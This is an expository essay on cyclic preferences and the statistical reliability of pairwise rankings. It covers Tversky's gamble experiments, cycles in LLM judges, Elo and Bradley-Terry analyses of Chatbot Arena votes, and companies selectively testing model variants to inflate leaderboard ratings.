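In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky set out to produce cycles in individual people's choices. He used five gambles, each paying either a prize or nothing.

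| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each card gave the prize as a number but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. Tversky expected some people to overlook a difference of 1/24 in the chance of winning and take the larger prize, and so choose a over b, b over c, c over d and d over e. The difference in chance between a and e is easy to see, so the same people would choose e over a, completing a cycle.

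Eighteen Harvard students came to a preliminary session, and Tversky invited back the eight whose choices already leaned towards this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each chose between every pair of gambles 20 times, with other gambles mixed in to make earlier choices harder to remember. Six of the eight produced cycles in their majority choices, all in the expected direction. One student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but also chose e over a 85% of the time. Tversky's statistical test rejected consistent preferences for five of the six. When he explained transitivity to the students, they were almost certain their choices had satisfied it.

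In a second experiment, students chose between imaginary college applicants with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skills. Tversky again selected the students, taking 15 out of 36. He adjusted the applicants' scores to the differences in ability that each student tended to overlook. About 31% of the triples of applicants formed cycles, compared with the 20% he would have expected from people with consistent preferences who sometimes wavered.

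A judge of chatbot answers could follow a similar rule, choosing the more accurate answer if the difference in accuracy is large and the better-written one otherwise. Suppose three answers score 1, 2 and 3 for accuracy and 3, 2 and 1 for writing, and the judge ignores one-point differences in accuracy. The judge then prefers the first answer to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first.

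Tversky proved that when people compare two options on three or more attributes, one attribute at a time, and add up the advantages, they are sure to avoid cycles of this kind only if every advantage counts in exact proportion to its size. Someone who gives each option a total score and compares the totals can never produce a cycle. Showing two answers side by side makes it easy to compare them attribute by attribute, so pairwise voting may encourage the kind of judgment that a single scale fits worst.

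However, Tversky chose both the gambles and the students to produce cycles, and he wrote that his experiments did not address whether human preferences are transitive in general. When he doubled the gaps in the chance of winning, only 6 of 36 new students showed the pattern in a screening session, compared with 13 for the original gambles. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on preference training, cites his study among others for the claim that human preferences "often exhibit" cycles. The study shows that cycles can occur, but not how often.

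### Real cycles or noise

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argued that Tversky's data may not contain cyclic preferences. Their example is a version of Condorcet's paradox with days in place of voters. A professor teaches in a different building on each of three days and always prefers to meet a student at the nearest of three places, A, B and C. Over the three days, the professor can choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each two thirds of the time, even though her preferences are consistent on any given day.

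Preferences that shift but are consistent at every moment still have to obey a limit:

P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1

Someone who chooses x over y 90% of the time and y over z 90% of the time must therefore choose x over z at least 80% of the time. Regenwetter and colleagues found that only one of Tversky's eight students broke this limit by more than chance could explain. They also cited a 1985 re-analysis by Iverson and Falmagne, which found that Tversky had used the wrong statistical test. With the right test, the majority cycles were significant for only one student. In the 20 years before 2011, by their count, researchers cited Tversky's paper more than 600 times and the correction fewer than 25 times.

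Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students. They used Tversky's gambles, with prizes adjusted for inflation, and two other sets of gambles, and again asked about each pair 20 times. Two of the 54 resulting sets of choices, both from the same person, broke the limit significantly, which is about as many as chance alone would produce.

Part of this defence does not help a rating system, because the Bradley-Terry model has to match how often one option beats another. The professor's choices violate the model even though she is consistent every day. The 1985 correction matters more for ratings because it means most of the majority cycles could have arisen by chance.

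*Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) used response times to separate preferences from noise. People choose slowly when they are nearly indifferent, which is also when they make the most errors, so a cycle of fast choices is hard to explain as error. The researchers accepted that a person prefers x to y only if the person chose x more often than y within every time limit, however short.

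They applied this test to two existing experiments on gambles, with 60 and 30 participants. Among the sets of gambles where every preference passed, an average of 19% per person formed cycles in the larger experiment and 14% in the smaller one. For example, three of one participant's preferences passed the test and formed a cycle. This person chose a 41% chance of $400 over a 38% chance of $425 in 65% of trials, the $425 gamble over a 35% chance of $450 in 90%, and the $450 gamble over the $400 one in 60%.

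This is stronger evidence than Tversky's that some people have cyclic preferences, provided that noise does not favour either option and that stronger preferences lead to faster choices. But both experiments were designed to study transitivity and used gambles much like his. In *Predictably intransitive preferences*, Butler and Pogrebna (2018) designed sets of lotteries in which each could be more likely than the next to pay the larger amount, and the last more likely than the first. A cycle could then be the most common pattern of choice. Chatbot answers have more attributes than a gamble and no stated odds, so the rates from these experiments do not apply to them.

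### When people disagree about answers

Studies of AI answers often report agreement between two judges rather than the consistency of one. In Anthropic's 2022 project, researchers and crowdworkers agreed on about 63% of pairs. A figure like that could arise because the judges consistently prefer different answers, or because each judge is inconsistent.

Suppose all judges share one standard but make mistakes, so that each chooses the better answer three times in four. Two of them will agree 62.5% of the time, either because both are right or because both are wrong. Now suppose nobody makes mistakes, but people have lasting differences in taste, and on every pair of answers three quarters of them prefer one and a quarter prefer the other. Two people drawn at random will also agree 62.5% of the time.

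Asking the same person twice would separate the two cases. A judge who makes mistakes would repeat a choice only 62.5% of the time, while a judge with a different taste would always repeat it. In the 2016 translation contest, judges agreed with themselves more than with each other, so their disagreements probably came from both mistakes and differences in taste, unless they remembered their earlier answers. More votes average out mistakes but don't remove differences in taste. When tastes differ, the pooled votes can form a cycle even if every judge is consistent.

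Kargi and Salinas measured how often eight LLM judges agreed with Arena's voters, using about 25,000 battles per judge. When both the judge and the voter picked a winner, they agreed 72% to 78% of the time. When ties counted as a third verdict, agreement fell to between 44% and 49%. Agreement depends on how far apart the answers are, so these rates are not evidence that an LLM judge represents people better than Anthropic's researchers represented their crowdworkers.

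Despite this modest agreement, the eight judges ranked 55 models in nearly the same order as the voters, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.98. They were less accurate about how far apart the models were, with ratings off by an average of 27 to 63 Elo points. They tended to rate strong models too high and weak ones too low. Kargi and Salinas traced most of the error to counting every win equally, whether a judge had scored the answers 8 and 2 or 9 and 8. When they turned each score difference into a probability of winning before fitting the ratings, the average error fell to about 18 points.

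A judge's agreement with people is also a poor guide to whether it will rank models correctly. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) simulated judges that each agreed with people on exactly 60% of pairs. Judges whose errors fell mainly on pairs far apart in quality produced much worse rankings than those whose errors were spread evenly. Mistakes on close pairs did less harm because the rating model already predicts nearly even results for them.

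### Cycles and answer order in LLM judges

Researchers can show an LLM judge the same two answers in both orders without its first verdict influencing its second. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) used this to test two OpenAI models as judges on AlpacaEval, a standard set of instructions. Each judge compared every pair of answers twice in each order, and the researchers averaged the results. The table shows how often the verdicts on three models' answers to one instruction were not transitive.

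| Models compared | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral-7B (far apart) | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet (last two close) | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| Yi-34B, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral-7B (first two close) | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 (all close) | 8.5% | 20.9% |

A judge that tossed a coin for each pair would produce a cycle 25% of the time, since two of the eight possible sets of verdicts are cycles. GPT-3.5-Turbo did little better. On more than 96% of instructions, it changed at least one of its three verdicts when the answers swapped places, so it was mostly responding to their order. GPT-4-Turbo was much steadier, but it still produced some cycles on instructions where order made no difference to any verdict, so order explains only part of the problem. When asked to reason step by step, it was less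 sensitive to order but produced more cycles.

The cycles disappeared when Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all instructions. None of the 1,140 possible triples of the twenty models formed one. The win rates were still slightly inconsistent. GPT-4-Turbo, which was also one of the models being ranked, tied with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. GPT-4-Turbo should then also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%.

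Such small errors matter on AlpacaEval because it ranks models by their win rate against a single baseline model. When Xu and colleagues tried each of the 20 models as the baseline, only 20% of models kept the same rank. Comparing every model with every other and fitting Bradley-Terry scores removed the need for a baseline. With a correction for answer length, this method also raised the rank correlation with Arena from 0.950 to 0.964.

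Newer tests cover more triples. If a judge compares every pair among n items without ties, the number of cycles follows from how many comparisons each item won:

cycles = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ s(s − 1)/2

where s is an item's number of wins and the sum runs over all the items. The formula works because a triple without a cycle has exactly one item that beats the other two. *JEV versus LLMs*, a set of political science replications, reports such a count for JEV, a model that gives a probability with each choice. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) found 639 cycles among the 82,160 triples that 80 responses can form, or 0.8%.

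JEV was less reliable about the size of differences. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model requires A to beat C more than 80% of the time. JEV's probabilities put A ahead of C in 98% of 11,841 triples, but A's probability of beating C was at least as high as the larger of the other two probabilities in only 80%. Swapping the order of the statements mainly changed choices to which JEV gave a low probability. It changed 37% of those below 50% and none of those above 95%.

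Whether a judge's verdicts count as intransitive can depend on how researchers treat ties. Brocai and Becker tested six LLM judges on 200 school texts, which teachers had compared for readability, and 200 student essays. They presented each pair in both orders and treated a changed verdict as a tie. No judge produced a measurable share of true cycles. But in 4% to 29% of triples, depending on the judge, A tied with B and B tied with C while A beat C. *TrustJudge* (2025) counts this pattern as a violation of transitivity, though one would expect it from a judge that can't detect small differences but can detect their sum.

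The direction of the order effect also varied with the task. When GPT-5.4-mini changed its verdict, it had favoured the first text in 97% of cases for the school texts but only 3% for the essays. A fixed correction for position would therefore make its verdicts worse on one of the two tasks. Sensitivity to order did not always make the ranking worse. On the school texts, Gemma-3-4B kept its verdict on only 22% of pairs and GPT-5.4-nano on 78%, yet their rankings matched the teachers' about equally well.

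Cycles were more common in *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers to questions. The rates were 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. These are not directly comparable with the other rates, because the test excludes triples in which the first two verdicts rule out a cycle. On the remaining triples, a judge choosing at random would produce a cycle half the time.

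A judge can also avoid cycles in one run and give a different ranking in the next. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) had three LLMs decide who should get housing or emergency care first. Llama produced the fewest cycles, but Qwen's rankings changed least from run to run. Neither measure can detect a consistent bias. A judge that always chose the longer of two answers would produce no cycles and the same ranking every time, whether or not the longer answers were better.

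## Re-analyses of leaderboard votes

Visitors to Arena write their own prompts and rarely judge the same two answers twice, so researchers can't test their consistency as Tversky did with his students. They can instead refit the ratings to the recorded votes after changing, for example, the order of the votes, the formula, or which votes count. If a small change reorders the models, the published ranking was less certain than it looked.

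### Shuffling the games

*Elo Uncovered* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023) measured how much the order of games alone can change an Elo rating. It simulated 1,000 games between two models and replayed the same results in up to 10,000 random orders. When the better model won 60% of the games, it stayed clearly ahead in every order. When it won only slightly more than half, the two ratings often crossed, and the final ranking could depend on which games came last. A larger K made this worse, while averaging over at least 100 orders stabilized the ratings.

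The same pattern appeared in people's judgments of answers to 400 prompts. Flan-T5-XXL beat a smaller model of the same family 64% of the time, and its lead hardly depended on the order of the judgments. The 7-billion-parameter version of Dolly beat the 12-billion version 51% of the time, and either could rank first depending on the order. Averaging the ratings over many shuffled orders makes them more stable but adds no information, so a 51% win rate on 400 prompts could still easily be luck.

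Boubdir and colleagues also concluded that Elo ratings do not guarantee transitivity, but their simulations are weak evidence for this. In one, A beat B 75% of the time, B beat C 51% of the time, and A and C never played, so the results could not contain a cycle. With K = 1, C still finished 19 points above B. The more likely cause is the small K, which lets each game change a rating by at most one point. B lost points to A faster than C lost them to B, and the simulation ended before C had fallen far enough. With K = 16, B finished 8 points above C, close to the 7 points that a 51% win rate implies.

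Averaging ratings over thousands of vote orders may still not settle a close ranking. In *Ranking Unraveled*, Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2024) ran two separate sets of 10,000 shuffles with K = 25, and two models swapped places from one set to the other. By Szczecinski's formula, an average over that many orders is accurate to about half a point, so the two models were probably practically tied.

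Chess players do change in skill, so the order of their games matters. In *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) shuffled a year of online chess games 100 times and found that the ratings from the true order differed noticeably from the shuffled ones.

### Triples of models

Daynauth and colleagues tested how well a ranking matches the majorities in the votes. They looked for triples of models in which A won most of its battles with B, and B won most of its battles with C. A ranking keeps the triple if it lists them in the order A, B, C. They used 244,978 Arena battles among 57 models, and 2,858 comparisons among 11 models from SLAM, a tool for comparing models on tasks from a particular business or field.

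| Method | Arena triples kept | SLAM triples kept |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 77.3% | 56.7% |
| Elo | 68.2% | 52.5% |
| Glicko | 56.5% | 53.3% |
| Markov chain | 51.4% | 51.7% |

The Markov chain method sends imaginary walkers from model to model, usually towards the winner of a battle, and ranks the models by how often the walkers visit them. A random ranking would keep the order of one triple in six, so all four methods do much better than chance.

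Few of the other 23% of Arena triples are cycles. The same researchers counted 393 cycles among the 29,260 possible groups of three from 57 models, or about 1.3%. Any ranking has to break a cycle, but this explains less than 3 of the 23 percentage points. In the rest, the ranking reversed at least one majority. A small share of reversed pairs can produce this result because each triple contains three pairs. If 8% of pairs were in the wrong order and the errors were spread at random, about 22% of triples would contain at least one error.

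A ranking that reverses a majority may not be wrong. Pairs of Arena models averaged about 150 battles each, and a model that would win 48% of battles in the long run still has about a 30% chance of winning most of 150. A Bradley-Terry fit also uses both models' results against everyone else, so its ranking can be correct even when it reverses such a majority. The SLAM pairs had only about 50 comparisons each, which helps explain why every method kept fewer triples there. The measure shows how closely a ranking follows the recorded majorities, including those that arose by chance.

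The number of triples a method keeps is also a poor guide to how well it predicts. Daynauth and colleagues fitted each method to three quarters of the Arena data and predicted the rest. On a scale from 0 to 1, Elo scored 0.90 and Bradley-Terry 0.82, although Bradley-Terry had kept more triples. They blamed uneven matchmaking, which they thought had led Bradley-Terry to overrate strong models such as GPT-4-Turbo. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the mathematics, because a Bradley-Terry fit reproduces each model's total wins in the data it uses. The cause may be the treatment of ties or some other detail of the calculation.

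### Good predictions from a false model

Tang and colleagues compared the methods on a larger set of Arena data, with 1.5 million battles among 129 models, and on seven sets of game results. They first tested whether the Bradley-Terry model was true. They randomly split each set of results into two halves and used the first half to calculate extra information about the players. If the model is true, this information can't improve a Bradley-Terry fit to the second half by more than chance. In all eight sets, it improved the fit by more than chance.

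The failure was harder to find in Arena's data than in most of the other datasets. The first version of the test missed it, but a second, which looked for cyclic patterns, detected it with about a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm. With so many games, a test can detect a departure from the model that is too small to matter, so Tang and colleagues also measured how well each method predicted the next result. They used the loss that trains reward models, averaged over all the games. Lower is better, and predicting 50–50 for every game gives 0.693.

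| Data | Games per player | Elo | Several numbers per player | Separate rate for each pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft | 39 | 0.571 | 0.583 | 0.675 |
| Tennis | 53 | 0.624 | 0.637 | 0.682 |
| Hearthstone | 4,626 | 0.690 | 0.685 | 0.685 |
| Arena | 23,157 | 0.661 | 0.661 | 0.662 |

The two methods on the right can represent cycles and Elo can't, yet Elo predicted tennis and StarCraft better. Tang and colleagues explain this by splitting the loss into two parts:

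total loss = loss of the best fixed scores in hindsight + regret

The first part is large when the model is wrong. Regret is the extra error from having to learn the scores while the games are going on. They show that, with suitably shrinking steps, Elo's average regret falls at least as fast as √(N/T) for N players and T games, even if the Bradley-Terry model is false. A method with a separate rate for each pair has to estimate far more numbers. The 7,245 tennis players form 26 million pairs, but the data contain only 190,230 matches. A simple model that is slightly wrong therefore predicts more accurately than a better model without enough data to fit it.

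Hearthstone, a card game in which the "players" are types of deck, has enough recorded games for the more flexible methods to predict results better. Arena has even more comparisons, but the flexible methods gain nothing there. This is the best evidence that rating each model with a single number loses little accuracy when predicting Arena's votes as a whole. It is consistent with Xu and colleagues' finding that the LLM judge's cycles vanished once they averaged its verdicts over many instructions.

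But the predictions are weak. A loss of 0.661 means the ratings typically gave the actual result a probability of about 52%. Ties account for some of the loss, because each tie adds at least as much as a coin-toss prediction would. The rest comes from closely matched models and, as in the translation contest, from differences between prompts and between judges.

Ratings that predict games well on average can also put players in the wrong order. Tang and colleagues constructed five players with a clear order from first to fifth, in which the second beats the third 60% of the time and both beat the fifth 99% of the time. In their schedule, the third plays only the fifth, and the second never plays the fifth. The second is instead linked to the fifth through the fourth. The second beats the fourth 70% of the time, and the fourth beats the fifth 51% of the time. The fitted Elo ratings wrongly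 place the third player about 640 points above the second. With 10,000 simulated games, the two players' margins of error didn't come close to overlapping, so the mistake couldn't be detected from them.

### Removing the votes that matter most

Another way to test a ranking is to find how few votes must be removed to change it. Checking every possible set of votes would take far too long, so Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, adapted a shortcut from statistics to test whether the top model's place is secure.

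1. Fit the Bradley-Terry scores to all the votes and find the model closest behind the leader.
2. Estimate how much the gap between the two would change if each vote were missing. The estimate uses the slope of the fit, so it doesn't require a new fit for every vote.
3. Sort the votes by this estimate, and remove those that help the leader most, up to a set share of the total.
4. Fit the scores again without them, and check whether the order has changed.
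5. If it hasn't, repeat the test with the next closest model.

The removed votes don't have to come from battles between the two models. Upsets affect the fit most, because a vote's effect is proportional to S − E, the gap between the actual and expected results. The method can miss a set of votes that would change the order, but the fourth step prevents it from reporting a change that doesn't happen.

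Removing two votes from a set of 57,477 Arena votes moved GPT-4-1106-preview into first place, ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. In both votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing three votes changed the top five.

| Data | Judges | Votes or games removed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | None | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
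| Chatbot Arena | LLM | 9 of 49,938 | 0.02% |
| WebDev Arena | Visitors | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| MT-bench | LLM | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-bench | Experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

MT-bench is a set of 80 questions that researchers wrote to separate models by ability. Huang and colleagues suggest that its ranking is more robust than those of the arenas because of its expert judges and carefully written questions. The questions may well matter, but there is less reason to think the experts do, since the ranking was also much more robust than the arenas' when an LLM was the judge. MT-bench also included only six models, and a ranking is harder to overturn when the leader is further ahead.

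Collecting more votes reduces the margin of error, but if the win rate stays the same, it doesn't change the share of votes that must be removed, in the worst case, to reverse a narrow lead. Suppose A wins 5,020 of 10,000 battles against B. Its lead is 40 votes, and chance alone moves the lead by about 100 votes in either direction, so chance could easily explain it. If A instead wins 502,000 of a million, the lead is 4,000 votes and chance moves it by about 1,000, so A is almost certainly better. In both cases, removing about 0.4% of the votes, all of them wins for A, reverses the order.

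Random removal affects the ranking much less because it takes votes from both sides. Huang and colleagues removed a random 1% of the Arena votes, about 575, and repeated this 100 times. The leader stayed first in 77 trials and lost its place in 23. A lead that such a small random cut can reverse that often must be less than a tenth of its standard error. The two versions of GPT-4 were therefore also tied by ordinary standards, as the two-vote result illustrates.

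The two tests can also give different results. WebDev Arena, where models build websites, had a single leader even after allowing for margins of error. No random cut of 1% of the votes displaced it, but removing 160 chosen votes, or 1.5%, ended its sole lead. The lead may still be correct, but it depends on a small group of votes, which matters if those votes come from unusual users or from people trying to influence the ranking.

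### Models, prompts and voters that change

When Arena's operators stopped combining the two versions of GPT-4 in late 2023, they found that voters had rated the March version 1201 and the June version 1152. A gap of 49 points means that voters should prefer the older version 57% of the time. OpenAI's service had switched from one to the other on June 27, so hardly any of the votes came from the same period. Chiang and colleagues offered three explanations:

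- Arena's visitors, or their prompts, had changed after the switch.
- The March version had never faced the models that joined later, so the comparison was unfair.
- Voters really did prefer the March version.

They brought the March version back and let it battle current models, including its successor. After 1,000 new votes it was still doing well, which favours the third explanation, because the two versions now faced the same visitors and opponents. GPT-3.5-Turbo had gone through a similar update, but its rating had barely moved, from 1106 to 1112. This also counts against a general change among voters, though such a change could have affected the two models differently. In November 2026 the March version of GPT-4 ranked 307th, still above the June version at 318th.

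The episode shows that bringing back an old model and collecting new votes can separate a change in models from a change in voters. Arena's later records offer less controlled evidence, but they show that all three drift. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes a clear case of changing prompts. In August 2025, Google's image model "nano-banana" attracted many visitors who wanted pictures. Some typed their requests into the arena for interpreting images, where the models could not produce any, and Arena had to filter out those battles.

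A larger shift began in March 2026, when Arena started turning a tenth of its ordinary chats, in which a visitor talks to one chosen model, into battles between two random models. It began counting these votes in the rankings in May. The new prompts were longer and harder, and more of them involved coding. The voters also behaved differently, favouring the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation.

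On Arena's video leaderboards, members of its Discord community used to vote on videos that other people had requested, but by March 2026 only the person who wrote the prompt could vote. A model's name on a leaderboard also doesn't always identify exactly what voters see. In August 2026 Arena replaced the scores of two Nvidia image models with scores from the models' own service, because the old scores came from an outside host. Since September 2025 it has also marked some scores as "preliminary". These belong to models that collected votes anonymously before their release, and Arena warns that the scores may shift as prompts and votes change afterwards.

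Arena reports the direction of these changes but rarely their size in points. Tang and colleagues found some indirect evidence of them in the votes. A model's running Elo rating at the time of a battle helped to predict the result, even after they fitted a Bradley-Terry model to all the battles. Drift in the models, prompts or voters would produce this result, but so would other failures of the Bradley-Terry model.

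Drift matters most in comparisons across years. Voters may never have compared a model from 2023 directly with one from 2026. In that case, only a chain of intermediate models links their ratings, and different people judged each link on different prompts.

### Adjusting for style

Arena corrected for the two new biases of 2026 by adding terms to the Bradley-Terry fit. It uses the same technique to adjust for style, because voters may prefer an answer for its length or its formatting, such as headings, lists and bold type. With one style feature, the model becomes

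P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_A − θ_B + βx)))

where x measures how much longer, or more heavily formatted, A's answer is than B's. The fit finds the scores and β together. If β is zero, style makes no difference. If it is positive, voters choose the longer answer more often than the models' scores would predict, and the fit credits that part of the win to length.

Suppose the usual difference in length between two models adds 0.3 to the exponent. The wordier model would then win 57% of battles against an equally good model. If it wins 60%, an ordinary fit puts it 70 points ahead, and the adjusted fit puts it 18 points ahead. The adjusted fit can separate the effect of length from that of model quality only because β is the same for every pair and each model's answers are sometimes longer than its opponent's and sometimes shorter.

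Two Arena tables from autumn 2026 roughly show how adjusting for style affects real scores. Without the adjustment, Anthropic's highest-ranked model scored 1516 and Meta's scored 1501. With it, what appear to be the same two models scored 1507 and 1511, putting Meta's ahead. But the second table includes more votes, and each score has a margin of 6 to 8 points, so style may explain only part of the change.

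The adjustment can also remove credit that a model deserves. A longer answer may win because it covers something the shorter one left out, but the formula treats useful length and padding the same way. It also assumes that style has the same effect on every prompt. In August 2025 Arena found that style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat, and went back to the plain Bradley-Terry fit as the default for search.

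### A leaderboard in November 2026

Arena's main text leaderboard ranked 427 models on November 22, 2026, using 9.2 million votes (Arena, 2026). The last column of the table shows the leader's expected score for each rating gap.

| Rank | Model | Rating | Points behind | Leader's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1527 | – | – |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | 1520 | 7 | 51.0% |
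| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon | 1512 | 15 | 52.2% |
| 4 | Muse Wonder | 1512 | 15 | 52.2% |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 1507 | 20 | 52.9% |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 1501 | 26 | 53.7% |

About a quarter of votes are ties, judging by how much the vote counts fall when Arena excludes ties. So in 100 battles against the third model, the leader would win about 40, tie 25 and lose 35. A visitor who used both models for a week would probably not notice which one was ahead.

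Larger rating gaps are easier to notice. The leader's expected score is 63% against DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which was rated 1436 and which Arena lists at about a hundredth of the price. It rises to 78% against Granite 4.1 8B, a small model rated 1305.

The top places are also uncertain. In the autumn table with the style adjustment, the leader had 1526 points, plus or minus 10, from 4,273 votes, and Arena said it could rank anywhere from first to third. Telling a 7-point lead from a tie would take about 7,000 battles between the two models if only direct battles were used. The lead also depends on what people ask. On prompts about software and IT, Gemini 4 Carbon was one point ahead of the next model, an expected score of 50.1%.

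## What AI companies did on a live leaderboard

Visitors would hardly notice a lead of a few points, but the company in front can announce it. Companies therefore have a reason to look for ways to gain points without improving their models. Arena's history since 2024 shows what some of them did and what the rules allowed.

### The Llama 4 release

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a language model whose weights anyone can download. In its announcement, Meta reported an Arena rating of 1417, which belonged to an "experimental chat version". Developers who downloaded Maverick got a different version. Tsai's *LLaMA Gaming AI Benchmarks* reports that the downloadable version ranked 32nd once Arena had collected votes on it. Wiggers reported in *Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranks below older rival AI models* that the older models above it included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5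 Pro.

Arena published more than 2,000 battles from the release. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes Llama 4's answers in those battles as longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. The experimental version's rating may therefore be partly due to style, but the battles don't show how many votes style decided.

Meta did not deny using a special version. Its spokesperson Ashley Gabriel told The Verge that Meta experiments with "all types of custom variants" and that this one was optimised for chat (report reproduced by the AI Incident Database). Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's vice-president for generative AI, denied that the company had trained its models on test questions, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. Arena's rules did not explicitly forbid custom versions, but Arena said Meta's interpretation of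 the policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" (quoted in Willison, 2025). It said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model for human preference, and promised to change the rules.

Nobody disputes which version Arena ranked, but the votes can't show what Meta intended. The best evidence of its intent comes from Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist. In January 2026, he said that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different tests, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. LeCun was not a neutral witness, since he was leaving to found his own company and criticised Meta's AI work more broadly in the same interview, but his account fits Meta's own announcement.

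### Anonymous tests before release

Arena had let companies test unreleased models since 2024. Under LMSYS's policy of May 2024, Arena added each model under an anonymous label and collected votes until the rating settled or the company withdrew the model. It then gave the company the rating privately and removed the model from the site. The company could therefore see the rating before deciding whether to release the model.

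In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated how companies used this procedure. They combined several datasets covering about 2 million battles, 243 models and 42 developers, from January 2024 to April 2025. Arena removes private tests from the data it publishes, so the researchers also collected 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025. They identified the anonymous models by asking each one who had made it.

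They used this method to attribute 27 anonymous variants to Meta, all in the run-up to Llama 4, and 10 to Google. Another 16 Meta variants appeared on the leaderboard for interpreting images. The startup Reka had one, and academic labs had none. A model can misidentify its developer, so some of the attributions may be wrong. Meta's lead also may not be typical, because the period coincided with its launch.

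The practice is not in dispute. In April 2025, LMArena (2025) reported more than 300 evaluations of unreleased models, and it tells visitors that companies test many variations to find the best one. The records show that Meta had many variants on the site and could compare their ratings, but they don't prove that it wanted to inflate a rating, since a developer might run the same tests to learn which model people like best. Outsiders can't work out what the ranking would have been without these tests, because LMArena gives the ratings of withdrawn variants only to the companies that made them.

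Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company with its own models on Arena. They began the study after noticing in late 2024 that one of those models appeared in fewer battles than its competitors. Cohere had a stake in the outcome, and so did Arena, whose reputation depended on it.

### The best of ten

A measured rating is the true rating plus a random error, so a company that picks the highest of several ratings will usually pick one with an error in its favor. Suppose it tests ten equally good variants, each with a true rating of 1400 and a standard error of 10 points, which is about the error after 1,200 votes against evenly matched opponents. The largest of ten random draws from a normal curve is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest measured rating will be about 1415. If the company publishes only that rating, it gains 15 points by luck, which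 is the gap between first and third place on Arena's leaderboard of November 2026.

| Variants tested | Average luck of the best, in standard errors | Inflation after 1,200 votes each | Inflation after 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 | 14 |

Singh and colleagues reported larger effects from a simulation. They give the gain as about 100 points for ten variants in one part of the paper and about 50 points for twenty in another. By the reasoning above, the measured ratings would need a standard deviation of about 65 points to produce the first gain and about 27 to produce the second. Random error after a few thousand votes is much smaller than either.

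Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. The table's figure of 14 points is close to this, but its calculation ignores ties and so slightly overstates the error. Arena's figure is the better estimate of how much luck alone can add, but it assumes that the variants are equally good. The Decoder reported that Singh and colleagues consider this assumption unrealistic because versions of a model often differ in ability.

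If the variants do differ, a company that tests many of them gains from both luck and real differences in rating. Suppose the true ratings of ten variants and the measurement error each have a standard deviation of 10 points. The measured ratings then have a standard deviation of about 14, and the best one lies about 22 points above the average variant. Half of that lead is luck, and the other half is real. Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, argues that the real half is not a bias, because helping companies choose their best model is part of a benchmark's job. That is reasonable if companies should be aiming for visitors' votes. The real half still gives a company that tests ten variants an advantage over one that tests only one, even if their models are equally good on average.

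The half of the gain that comes from luck shrinks after release as visitors keep voting. Suppose a company picks the highest-rated of ten equally good variants after 1,200 votes on each. Its rating will be inflated by 15 points on average. After another 1,200 votes the inflation falls to about 8 points, and after 10,800 new votes in total it is less than 2. The advantage is therefore greatest at launch, when a company is most likely to publicise the rating.

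Singh and colleagues also tried the strategy on Arena itself. They submitted the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, under two names and got ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Arena replied that the difference is ordinary noise because the margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlap. This is true, but a company could still have published the 1069, and the selection effect comes from choosing the higher of such noisy scores. In a second test, two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B got 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. Based on the margins of error, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time, so some of the difference was probably real.

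### Unequal shares of battles and data

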